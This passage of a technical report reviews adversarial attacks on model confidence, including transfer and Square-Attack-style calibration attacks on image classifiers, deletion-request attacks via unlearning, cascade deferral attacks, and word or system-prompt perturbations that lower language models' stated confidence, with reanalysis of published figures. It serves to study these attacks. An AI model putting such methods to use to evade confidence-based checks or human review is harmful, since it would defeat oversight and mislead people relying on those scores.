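Even the mismatched substitutes were trained on the same ImageNet photographs as their targets, with the same 1,000 classes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that transfer attacks in general rely on such knowledge of the target's training data and number of classes, and that this violates the black-box assumption. ACE depends directly on the shared classes, because step 2 needs the substitute's confidence in the label the target returned.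 To attack a hospital's model trained on private scans, an attacker would first have to find similar scans and train a substitute on them, and the ImageNet results don't show how well that would work.

A model's owner can measure how closely a substitute matches the model better than an attacker can. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose that owners test their models with some substitutes very similar to the target and some very different from it. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment, a score that compares the internal activations of two networks on the same inputs. An attacker with label queries has no access to the target's activations and has to guess how similar a substitute is.

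Attackers don't seem to benefit from choosing a substitute that is itself hard to attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended image classifiers by their resistance to white-box attacks. For ordinary attacks on the label, a substitute's resistance did not predict how well perturbations made on it would transfer.

### Transfer without a label check

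Obadinma and colleagues tested whether underconfidence attacks transfer between two very different architectures on CIFAR-100. They made the perturbations on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and applied them to a ResNet-50, which uses convolutions. They left out overconfidence attacks because the target models were already so accurate that such attacks could do little to skew their confidence.

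The ResNet's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.104 with perturbations that Square Attack found using the transformer's scores. It rose to 0.196 with perturbations from projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the transformer's gradient. Average confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.780 with Square Attack and to 0.729 with projected gradient descent. These effects were modest compared with the same group's direct attack on the ResNet using score queries, which raised the ECE to 0.540.

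Unlike ACE, this experiment had no step that checked the label on the new target. The perturbations preserved the transformer's labels, and nothing forced them to preserve the ResNet's. The published numbers show that this matters in a related test, where the target was an ensemble that averaged the outputs of the transformer and the ResNet:

| Images | ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy implied |
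|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.028 | 0.920 | at least 0.892 |
| Square Attack | 0.091 | 0.708 | at most 0.799 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.048 | 0.637 | at most 0.685 |

The last column was calculated for this report. The ECE can never be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so the accuracy must lie within the ECE of the average confidence. The gradient-made images must therefore have cut the ensemble's accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. Their ECE looks almost harmless because confidence and accuracy fell together. This attack doesn't count as label-preserving, and an owner who monitored accuracy would have noticed it.

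The ResNet results may partly reflect the same effect. If the ResNet's accuracy had stayed at 0.881, the overall gap after the gradient-based attack would have been 0.152, below the measured ECE of 0.196. Changed labels or uneven errors across the bins could account for the difference. ACE removes this ambiguity with a few label queries per image.

### Dropout and large steps

Monte Carlo dropout makes confidence random, which can greatly increase the number of score queries an attacker needs. It doesn't increase the number ACE needs, because the attacker doesn't measure the target's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked dropout networks with the same substitute as before, leaving dropout off in the substitute. They attacked softmax confidence, although the target's uncertainty estimate was the entropy of the averaged passes. In their white-box tests, attacking softmax confidence usually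 did more harm at larger perturbations than attacking the entropy directly.

At ε = 0.005, the AURC of MobileNetV2 with 30 dropout passes rose from 94.5 to 212.6, and that of VGG16 from 86.1 to 188.9. The results with 10 passes were almost identical (213.2 and 189.0), so the extra passes gave no protection. Dropout itself helped a little, since the same two networks reached 236.9 and 207.8 with plain softmax confidence. At ε = 0.05, their rankings were still slightly better than random with dropout, but worse than random with softmax.

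The label check is less reliable when the target model's outputs are random, because two identical queries can return different labels. Accuracy in the dropout tests changed by up to 0.14 percentage points, which is too little to raise suspicion.

A larger ε usually increases the AURC, but it can raise the error rate less when a system answers most of its inputs. When VGG16 answered more than 60% of the images, its error rate was higher at ε = 0.005 than at ε = 0.05. The same was true of the ResNet50 ensemble above 45% coverage with the matching substitute, and above 80% with the mismatched one. The AURC can still increase because a large rise in errors among the most confident answers can outweigh a smaller effect among the less confident ones.

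Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that large steps may overshoot because ACE computes the gradient once, at the original image, and follows it in a straight line. The direction may no longer lower or raise the confidence far from that image. They propose taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. On the substitute, this would use computing time but no queries. For the owner of a system with high coverage, the finding means that the largest perturbation is not necessarily the worst attack.

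### Doing without the true labels

Step 3 of ACE requires the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggested that a second accurate model could supply them but did not test this. A made-up example shows the errors this could introduce. Suppose the target gets 240 of 1,000 images wrong, and the attacker treats every disagreement with the second model as a mistake by the target. The second model gets 150 images wrong. On 100 of these it gives the same wrong label as the target, so the attacker misses the target's mistakes. On 40 the target is right, so the attacker wrongly counts its predictions as mistakes. On the other 10 the two models give different wrong labels, so the attacker correctly counts the target's predictions as mistakes.

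The attacker then raises the confidence of 180 answers, of which 140 are wrong and 40 right. If the attack moves all of them to the top of the ranking, a user who accepts only the 180 most confident answers gets an error rate of 78%, compared with 100% if the attacker had the true labels. The attacker also lowers the confidence of the 100 shared mistakes, which helps the owner. The suggestion therefore works fairly well, provided that the second model doesn't repeat too many of the target's mistakes. An attacker with only one other model faces a trade-off, because a near-copy of the target gives the best gradient but repeats the target's mistakes and so gives the worst labels.

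A newer result suggests that the attacker may not need a second model. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tests an attacker who assumes that high-confidence answers are right and low-confidence answers are wrong, then lowers the high scores and raises the low ones. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for an uninformative score. For two confidence scores computed from the models' internal activations, the attack reduced AUROC from 0.70–0.85 to 0.26–0.46. When the attacker had the true labels, AUROC fell to about 0.1 or less.

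The trick works because the original confidence contains information about which answers are right. Reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 gives an AUROC of exactly 0.2. This attacker had the model's gradients and confidence scores. An ACE attacker has neither, but could try using the substitute's confidence as a guide.

### Transfer between newer models

The same 2026 paper gives the clearest evidence that transfer can fail. It took perturbations made for two vision-language models, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and tested each on three other models. Each pixel could change by at most 8/255. The perturbations lowered the AUROC of the confidence by 0.44 to 0.76 on the model they were made for, but by at most 0.051, and usually less than 0.03, on the other models.

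ACE did much more damage across architectures than the 2026 perturbations, with a perturbation about a sixth as large. This may be because ACE's substitute averaged ten networks, which favours directions that work on many models, while each 2026 perturbation came from a single model. It may also be because the ImageNet classifiers shared their training data and classes, while the vision-language models differ in their training data and in how they process images. An attack designed to transfer might do better, so the 2026 result does not show the most that substitutes can achieve.

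The paper also tests systems in which a second model checks the first one's answer. Across twelve pairs of models, the checking model's AUROC was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 on images made to attack the answering model. Even this drop probably overstates the threat, because for each item the paper used whichever available image hurt the checker most, and an attacker with no access to the checker couldn't make that choice.

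The attacker could then query the checker but see only its verdict on each answer, which is close to an answer-or-abstain signal. HopSkipJump, the label-only attack that follows the decision boundary, brought the average AUROC to 0.601, no better than the transferred images. It could reverse the verdict on about half of the items. On the pair with the strongest checker, the first reversal took a median of 132 queries, compared with 52 to 63 on pairs with weaker checkers. The attack failed on the verdicts the checker had been most certain about. On the strongest pair, the scores for those verdicts started an average of 0.335 from the cut-off, compared with 0.047 for the verdicts that changed.

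Transfer matters less when the attacker can download the target. Many services save money with a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and an expensive one takes over when the cheap model's confidence is low. A user who always wants the expensive model has a reason to lower that confidence. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attack such cascades using logits from the cheap model, if its weights are public, or from a substitute in the same family. The attacker doesn't know which confidence measure or threshold the service uses.

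Their attack shrinks the picture slightly and surrounds it with a 16-pixel border. The attacker trains the border once so that the cheap model's next-word probabilities match its normal ones rescaled with a temperature of 3 or 4. This spreads the probabilities out, so most confidence measures fall. On MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, the average probability of the chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04 for a small Gemma 4 model and from 0.73 to 0.09 for a small Qwen3-VL model. Agreement between repeated answers also fell, from 0.55 to 0.30 for the Gemma model and from 0.48 to 0.24 for the Qwen model.

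One border works on every image and needs no true labels and no queries for each new image. This is compatible with the vision-language study, in which a single perturbation for all images did hardly more harm than random noise, because that study measured ranking and kept every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Liu and colleagues let the border take any colours and aimed to lower every confidence, which can send all the questions to the expensive model even if the ranking stays intact.

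Other recent work still assumes full access. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies label-preserving attacks to graph neural networks, which classify items such as bank accounts by their links to other items. The attacker can see the model's gradients and adds or removes links. The results suggest that ACE would be hard to adapt to graphs. A single link can change the label, and many of the paper's first underconfidence attacks ended without altering the graph, mainly when the original confidence was around 0.55. ACE halves its step when the label would change, but an attacker can't make a change smaller than one link.

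### Attacks through deletion requests

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company delete their data. Machine unlearning methods remove that data's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, the attacker poses as an ordinary data provider and requests the deletion of training examples chosen to distort the model's confidence on certain inputs. The attacker does not alter the inputs, so a defence that checks them for perturbations cannot detect the attack.

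To lower confidence on the chosen inputs, the attacker tries to narrow the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes. Testing every possible set of deletions would take too long, so the attacker computes which change in the model's weights would shrink the gap fastest, then looks for deletions that would move the weights in nearly that direction. The attacker considers deleting only training examples that resemble the chosen inputs. Another term in the objective makes the final confidences resemble those of other examples in crowded regions of the data, where low confidence is common.

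The black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the target model, trains several substitutes, picks the deletion requests that work on them and submits the same requests to the target's owner. The attacker still needs part of the target's training data, which someone who only queries a service normally doesn't have.

The main experiment used a ResNet-18 and combined overconfidence and underconfidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the ECE of softmax confidence on the chosen inputs rose from 0.100 to 0.338. Deleting random examples left the ECE at 0.100, so the increase came from the choice of examples. The attack also raised the ECE of a deep ensemble from 0.115 to 0.287 and that of Monte Carlo dropout from 0.117 to 0.313. These figures measure the attack itself, not its performance in a black-box setting.

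In the black-box tests, also on CIFAR-10, the deletions still disrupted calibration when the target had a different architecture from the substitute. Deletions chosen for one unlearning method also worked on five others, including SISA, which divides the training data among several models and retrains only those trained on the deleted examples. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how the company carries out deletions, but the company has to accept the requests.

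## Experiments with queries that return confidence scores

ACE depends on the quality of its substitute model. An attacker who can see the target's confidence doesn't need a substitute, because each reply shows whether the last change to the input helped. By the estimate above, one useful gradient for a photograph takes about 12,500 score queries, but the main experiments on confidence allow at most 1,000 per image. This is enough because the attacks try random changes and keep the ones that work instead of estimating a gradient.

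### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed this kind of search to make image classifiers give wrong labels. It has four steps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift every colour channel up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Inside it, set each colour channel to ε above or ε below its original value, again at random.
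3. Query the model. If the square reduced the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, keep it. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each square the attacker tries uses one query, even if the attacker discards it. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels on a side to 3.

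Squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small square filters, and a square region fully covers the most filter positions for a given number of altered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with ε at 0.05. Successful attacks took an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. When the same number of altered pixels were scattered over the image, the average rose to 339. On a VGG-16 network the median was 1, so the stripes alone changed the label in at least half of the successful attacks.

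### Turning the search on confidence

*Calibration Attack* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) keeps Square Attack's random squares but changes most of the rest of the method. Its search rejects any square that changes the predicted label, even if the square improves the objective. It starts from the unaltered image because Square Attack's initial stripes tend to change the label. It also attacks images the model already misclassifies, which Square Attack ignores.

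The objective depends on the goal. Let k be the predicted class and pₖ its probability.

- The underconfidence attack minimizes pₖ − maxⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ, the gap between the top two classes. It stops when the gap falls below 0.01.
- The overconfidence attack minimizes 1 − pₖ and stops when pₖ exceeds 0.99.
- The maximum-miscalibration attack lowers confidence on the images the model gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong, so it needs the true labels.
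- The random-confidence attack draws a random goal for each image and moves the confidence up or down towards it. Its results should look less suspicious than a pile of scores at one or two values.

The experiments used 500 test images from each of three collections: CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (objects in 101 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The targets were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), and each result is an average over three training runs. Each attack could try up to 1,000 squares and change each pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13 steps of an 8-bit image. The 0.05 limit is ten times the size of the change with which ACE made a ResNet-50's ranking worse than random.

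On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack cut the ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 and raised its ECE from 0.052 to 0.540. It used an average of 74 queries per image. The next table gives the ECE in every setting.

| Target | Accuracy | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
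| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The maximum-miscalibration attack did the most damage in five of the six settings, but its lead over the underconfidence attack was small. The models classify at least 88% of images correctly, so the two attacks do the same thing to most images. An attacker who only wants a high ECE therefore doesn't need the true labels, although reversing the ranking still requires them or a substitute.

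The published query counts, as mean / median, are as follows.

| Target | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 74.3 / 42.7 | 16.0 / 1.0 | 72.9 / 41.5 | 68.9 / 42.7 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 333.8 / 259.7 | 75.7 / 1.0 | 182.6 / 286.5 | 178.5 / 289.3 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 197.5 / 103.0 | 12.1 / 1.0 | 142.1 / 102.2 | 139.4 / 104.7 |
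| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 118.5 / 62.0 | 524.7 / 510.5 | 104.8 / 62.7 | 106.4 / 70.3 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 325.5 / 273.7 | 52.1 / 1.0 | 150.7 / 269.7 | 129.0 / 315.0 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 169.8 / 88.3 | 94.9 / 3.7 | 137.1 / 88.3 | 129.5 / 97.2 |

Keeping the label doesn't seem to have saved any queries. The 74 queries for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 are about what Square Attack needed to change the label of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This makes sense because the underconfidence attack moves the input almost to the decision boundary. It also has to stop where the gap is below 0.01 but the label hasn't changed, and each square that overshoots this narrow range wastes a query.

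The medians of 1.0 for overconfidence are less impressive than they look. They probably come from images on which the model was already more than 99% confident, so no attack was needed.

### Unfinished attacks are missing from the counts

Some attacks use up their 1,000 queries without meeting the stopping rule. Obadinma and colleagues describe their query counts as the number needed "for the attacks to complete" and refer to the Square Attack paper, which counts only successful attacks. They don't state how they treated unfinished attacks, but this can be worked out from their numbers.

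The clearest case is a side experiment on the ViT and Caltech-101, in which the attack had to raise confidence by ten points from about 90%. The mean over three runs was 700.7 queries, with a standard deviation of 518.5. If no run can average more than 1,000 queries, the three runs must have averaged 1,000, 1,000 and 102 (derived here, as are the other calculations in this part). The final confidence averaged 93.2% and hardly varied between runs, so more than half of the attacks in every run must have missed the ten-point target. If those attacks had counted as 1,000 queries each, no run could have averaged 102. The third run's average must therefore include only the few attacks that succeeded, perhaps just one. In the other two runs, probably no attack succeeded and the software recorded the 1,000-query limit.

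The main results also contain many unfinished attacks. A finished underconfidence attack leaves a gap of less than 0.01 between the top two classes, so the top class can have a probability of at most 0.505. The average confidence of the ResNet-50 on Caltech-101 was still 0.605 after the attack, so at least 20% of the attacks must have been unfinished, even if every unfinished image had stayed at 100% confidence. Including them at 1,000 queries each raises the average number of queries from 334 to about 470 or more.

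The mean query counts for the maximum-miscalibration and random-confidence attacks have another problem. In a version of the experiment that limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, the maximum-miscalibration attack on the same model had a mean of 40.8 queries and a median of 227.2. Both figures can't describe the same attacks, because half of the values are at or above the median, so the mean must be at least half the median, or about 114. Most likely, unfinished attacks were counted as zeros in these means and left out of the medians.

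If so, the size of the shortfall shows what share of attacks finished. On Caltech-101, the maximum-miscalibration attack's mean of 182.6 is 55% of the underconfidence attack's 333.8. That would mean that about 55% of attacks finished and that the true average was around 640 queries. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives about 98% finished and an average of around 90. The headline figure of 74 queries is therefore roughly right, but the Caltech-101 figures may understate the number of queries needed by half or more. Unfinished attacks can still do harm, and the ECE of 0.361 on Caltech-101 includes them.

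### Why lowering confidence takes fewer queries

To compare lowering and raising confidence fairly, Obadinma and colleagues took images that the model classified with confidence within one percentage point of 80% or 90%, and counted the queries needed to move that confidence ten points in each direction.

| Target | From 80%: down | From 80%: up | From 90%: down | From 90%: up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
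| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 17.5 | 30.0 | 39.4 | 225.6 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 9.2 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 98.5 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 8.8 | 55.8 | 20.0 | 883.7 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 149.5 | 323.9 | 264.7 | 700.7 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 16.1 | 140.1 | 31.0 | 235.3 |

Lowering confidence was easier than raising it in every case, partly because a ten-point rise and a ten-point drop don't require equally large changes in the network's logits. A ten-point rise from 90% would have to end at 100%, which a softmax output can approach but not reach. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50's confidence ended at an average of 99.0%, so the attacks apparently stopped at the usual limit of 99%.

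In log-odds, which follow the network's logits more closely, the difference is plain. On that model, the attacks that started at 80% ended at averages of 67.9% and 91.3%, shifts of 0.64 and 0.96. The upward shift is 1.5 times as large, and it took 1.5 times as many queries. From 90%, the attacks ended at 77.9% and 99.0%. The upward shift is 2.6 times as large but took 4.3 times as many queries, so distance explains some of the extra cost there, though not all of it. (The log-odds comparison is derived here.)

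Distance explains much less on the ViT, where raising confidence from 80% on CIFAR-100 took more than six times as many queries as lowering it. A likely reason is that training makes a network confident on natural images, and random coloured squares make an image less natural, so most squares would lower the confidence. If the counts leave out unfinished attacks, the true gap is wider than the table shows, because attacks that raise confidence fail more often. The ViT's mean and median are both 883.7, with the same standard deviation, which suggests that only one or two attacks per run succeeded out of nearly 400.

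An attacker who wants to flood human reviewers has to lower the model's confidence, which takes fewer queries than raising it. If a system passes an image to an expert whenever confidence is below 80%, an attacker needs fewer than ten queries to get an image that starts at 90% on the CIFAR-100 ResNet below that threshold.

### Perturbation size, iterations and model size

The group tested five values of ε from 0.005 to 0.25 on the ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100. The ECE was already high at the small values, rose steeply and then levelled off. The underconfidence attack gained very little from a larger ε. Maximum miscalibration was the strongest attack at every value. Its curve was similar on the ViT and on the other two datasets, Caltech-101 and GTSRB, although the ECE rose less steeply on those datasets.

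The maximum-miscalibration attack left the ResNet-50 badly miscalibrated after 100 iterations, and increasing the count from about 500 to 5,000 made little difference. At each of the four iteration counts tested, the attack produced a higher ECE than the original Square Attack, which reduces accuracy instead.

Larger models take more queries to attack, but that hardly protects them. The table shows the underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100. Swin is another family of transformers.

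| Target | Accuracy | Mean queries | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.854 | 60.5 | 0.037 | 0.531 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.881 | 74.3 | 0.052 | 0.540 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.883 | 90.4 | 0.051 | 0.538 |
| ViT-base | 0.935 | 118.5 | 0.064 | 0.572 |
| ViT-large | 0.936 | 154.0 | 0.037 | 0.536 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.883 | 109.1 | 0.040 | 0.500 |
| Swin-Small | 0.899 | 139.8 | 0.036 | 0.507 |
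| Swin-Base | 0.939 | 191.8 | 0.034 | 0.464 |
| Swin-Large | 0.943 | 177.8 | 0.026 | 0.455 |

The number of queries rises by half from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, and the final ECE stays the same. The larger Swin models end with a slightly lower ECE than the smaller ones, but confidence scores with an ECE of 0.455 are still useless as probabilities.

The maximum-miscalibration attack did more damage to both the ResNet-50 and the ViT when some classes had far fewer training images than others. Models trained on this imbalanced data were also less accurate and usually worse calibrated before the attack.

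### Damage that ECE doesn't measure

The overconfidence attack looks like a failure when judged by ECE, because it improved the ECE in four of the six settings. The ViT on CIFAR-100, for example, was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of only 88.2%, so raising its confidence brought it closer to its accuracy.

If every confidence rises to 1, the ECE equals the error rate, so it cannot exceed 0.119 for a model that is right 88.1% of the time or 0.028 for one that is right 97.2% of the time. The attack on the ResNet-50 reached that limit on both CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. The measured values are slightly higher, presumably because accuracy on the 500 attacked images was a little different.

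The attack still harms anyone who uses the confidence to decide which answers to check. The ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 rose to 0.996, so at most 4% of its answers can have had a confidence below 90%. A system that sends answers below 90% to an expert would leave nearly all answers unchecked, including at least two thirds of the mistakes. Obadinma and colleagues make the general point that when every input gets nearly the same score, the score is meaningless, whatever the ECE.

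The random-confidence attack should also make the score meaningless, by making it unrelated to correctness, but its published results don't quite fit that description. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the ResNet-50 would be about 88% accurate at every confidence level. With an average confidence of 0.514, its ECE could then be at most about 0.49 (derived here), but the measured ECE was 0.558. For both figures to be right, the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.80 confidence after the attack and the right ones at most 0.48. Random goals alone would not produce such a gap. Either the attack was less random than described, or one of the two figures is wrong.

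### The highest possible ECE

How bad could the calibration get if an attacker had unlimited queries and had to keep every label? Obadinma and colleagues derive the limit for a model with accuracy q and K classes. The worst case for a wrong answer is a confidence of 1, which gives an error of 1. The worst case for a right answer is the lowest confidence that a top class can have. That is 1/K, when all classes are equally likely, and the error is then 1 − 1/K. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

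ECE_max = q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this is 1 − 0.881/100, or 0.991. The maximum-miscalibration attack reached 0.606.

The underconfidence attack tries to close the gap between the top two classes, and it stops once they tie, however much of its perturbation size and query budget is left. Two classes at 50% each satisfy this stopping rule as well as a hundred classes at 1% each. The group says a larger ε hardly strengthens the attack because confidence has already fallen almost as far as it can. That is true of the gap, but after a two-way tie the model's confidence in its top class could still fall well below 50%.

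If every right answer had ended in an exact two-way tie and every wrong one at full confidence, the ECE would have been 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 1, or about 0.56. The measured 0.606 is a little higher, so some of the probability must have spilled over to a third class and beyond. The published averages show how much. An ECE of 0.606 together with an average confidence of 0.502 is possible only if the right answers ended at an average of about 0.44 and the wrong ones at 0.95 or more. Nearly all of the distance to 0.991 therefore comes from right answers that stopped near 0.44 when they could in principle have gone down to 0.01. (These figures are derived here.)

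The tie only partly explains the result on Caltech-101, where unfinished attacks also kept the ECE down. A two-way tie on every right answer would give an ECE of about 0.52 for either model, but the attack reached only 0.397 and 0.415. More queries might have raised it.

Confidence can fall much further without changing the label. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows a photograph of a Samoyed that a ResNet50 still classifies correctly after an attack, but with 2.3% confidence. This is a single picture, and it doesn't show how many score queries such a result would take.

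Dang and colleagues, who attack graph networks with full access, also criticize the two-class gap. They replace it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's output and a uniform distribution, which is zero only when all classes are equally likely. A query attacker could compute this objective from the same queries if the service returns the probability of every class. If it returns only the top score, the attacker could minimize pₖ itself, which is also lowest when all classes are equally likely. Either change would need a new stopping rule, and the search might slow near a tie, because a useful square would have to lower the probabilities of the top two classes together.

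Whether the extra damage is worth the queries depends on the system under attack. If the system abstains when confidence is below 80%, a confidence of 50% has the same effect as 1%.

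## Experiments on language models that state their confidence

An image classifier can return a probability with every label, but a chat model normally returns only text. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) note in *Confidence Elicitation* that researchers therefore consider attacks based on output probabilities unrealistic against commercial language models. Word probabilities would also be an awkward measure of confidence, because a model can split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which are the same answer.

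Users and attackers can ask a model how sure it is of its answer. An attacker can try to make the stated confidence wrong, or use it to guide changes to the answer.

### How a reply becomes a confidence score

Obadinma and Zhu, in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested four ways of getting a number:

- In the base method, the model gives the letter of its answer and a percentage.
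- In the chain-of-thought method, it reasons step by step first and then gives both.
- In the multi-step method, it rates each step of its reasoning as well as the final answer, and the score is the geometric mean of the ratings.
- In the self-consistency method, it answers three times. The score is the average of the three percentages, and the most common answer counts as the final one.

The first three methods use a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt should give the same reply. Self-consistency uses a temperature of 0.7, which makes replies vary.

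The geometric mean makes the multi-step score sensitive to a single low rating. Ratings of 90%, 70% and 85% give a score of 81%, but if the 70% falls to 10%, the score drops to 42%.

Software then looks for the letter and the percentage in the reply. If it can't find them, it records the answer as "none of the above" and the confidence as 1 divided by the number of options, or 25% for a question with four.

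Stated confidence bears little relation to the probabilities inside the network. On Llama-3-8B, Obadinma and Zhu measured the rank correlation between the stated percentage and the probability of the chosen answer. It was mostly near zero before any attack and ranged from −0.52 to 0.31.

### Small changes to the wording

The main targets were Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in April 2024, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. A smaller set of tests covered Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, both from spring 2024.

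The group attacked 200 questions each from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning).

One attack removes each word of the question in turn to find which ones affect the confidence most, then replaces those words with synonyms. Another also introduces misspellings. A third goes through the question and replaces, swaps or deletes words at random, and a fourth makes random typos for up to 25 rounds. A separate language model has to judge every altered question similar in meaning to the original. The attacks aim only to lower the confidence, and they stop if the answer changes.

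In their study, Obadinma and Zhu usually assume the attacker is someone other than the person querying the model. They describe a lawyer who uses a model to screen old cases and reads only those it marks as relevant with high confidence. Someone who can edit the case database could lower the model's confidence on some relevant cases, so the lawyer would never read them. An attacker might instead alter the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or the worked example that shows the model how to reply.

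The table gives averages over the question sets and the methods of asking. Falls in confidence are in percentage points.

| Attack | Target | Prompts affected | Fall when affected | Fall over all prompts | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 | 29.3% | 18.5 | 5.8 | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random word changes in the question | Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 | 42.5% | 17.6 | 7.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
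| Random word changes in the system prompt | Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 | 43.0% | 24.5 | 11.2 | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Random word changes in the question | Llama-3-70B | 32.5% | 13.2 | 4.7 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Random word changes in the question | GPT-4o | 46.7% | 11.9 | 6.6 | 25.0% | 58.4% |

Obadinma and Zhu report reductions in average confidence of up to 30%. Typos in StrategyQA questions caused the largest drop. They lowered GPT-3.5's multi-step confidence score on 84.5% of prompts by an average of 35.8 points, or about 30 points averaged over all prompts. The multi-step method was generally the most vulnerable but also the least overconfident, so choosing it for its better calibration increases vulnerability to these attacks.

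These attacks need few calls to the model. Successful attacks with random word changes took an average of 9.2 rounds. A round that replaces a word tries five synonyms, and any other round makes one change. If the three kinds of change are equally likely, 9.2 rounds take about 21 calls (derived here). Self-consistency triples the number of calls.

A model's stated confidence depends very little on what the question says. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words one after another, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even with most of the question gone. Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers also barely changed it. On a set of altered film reviews, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3% with the base method, while its average confidence fell from 92.7% to 90.4%. An attacker who wants confident mistakes may therefore only need to cause mistakes.

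### Keeping the lowest of many answers

A search that keeps low scores will find some even if its changes have no systematic effect. Suppose that confidence varies at random from one try to the next with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of 25 tries is then about 10 points below the average. The published pseudocode compares each try with the original confidence, not with the lowest so far, so the software may have kept the last low score instead of the lowest. In that case chance would account for about 4 points. (Both figures are derived here.)

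The same study shows that confidence varies in this way. As a control for another attack, Obadinma and Zhu added random words about confidence to the system prompt. This changed the stated confidence on 58% of prompts for Llama-3-8B and 39% for GPT-3.5, but the average fell by only 0.3 and 0.8 points, respectively, because increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. An attack that tries many small changes and keeps only those that lower confidence would therefore appear to succeed.

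How this affects the results depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, the altered question should give the same low score again, so the attacker has found a wording that works, even if by luck. With self-consistency, the low score may itself be a chance result that disappears when someone asks again. If single replies have a standard deviation of 5 points, an average of three has a standard deviation of 2.9, and the lowest of 25 such averages is expected to be 5.7 points below the mean. With typos, GPT-3.5's self-consistency score on affected prompts fell by less than that, 4.8 points on TruthfulQA and 4.4 on MedMCQA. For chance alone to explain Llama-3-8B's falls of about 12 points on the same datasets, single replies would need a standard deviation of about 10 points.

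The study's main results lack the obvious control of asking the altered questions again and reporting the new scores. Its control with random words makes one change and keeps the result, so it doesn't correct for choosing among many changes. The self-consistency results are therefore weak evidence of an attack, but the results at temperature 0 show that low-scoring wordings exist and are easy to find.

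### When the answer changes as well

ACE and the calibration attacks on images keep the predicted label, but these attacks often change the answer, and the confidence afterwards belongs to a different answer. An owner who monitors accuracy might notice. On StrategyQA, however, a wrong answer that changes can only become right. With chain-of-thought prompts, random word changes altered 43 of GPT-3.5's 146 right answers and 46 of its 54 wrong ones. If every changed answer was a valid "true" or "false", accuracy went from 73% to 74.5%. (These counts are worked out here from the published percentages.)

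The same calculation for Llama-3-8B implies, implausibly, that the attack raised accuracy from 54% to 79.5%, by changing 31 of 108 right answers and 82 of 92 wrong ones. Many of these apparent changes were probably replies that the software could not read, either before or after the attack.

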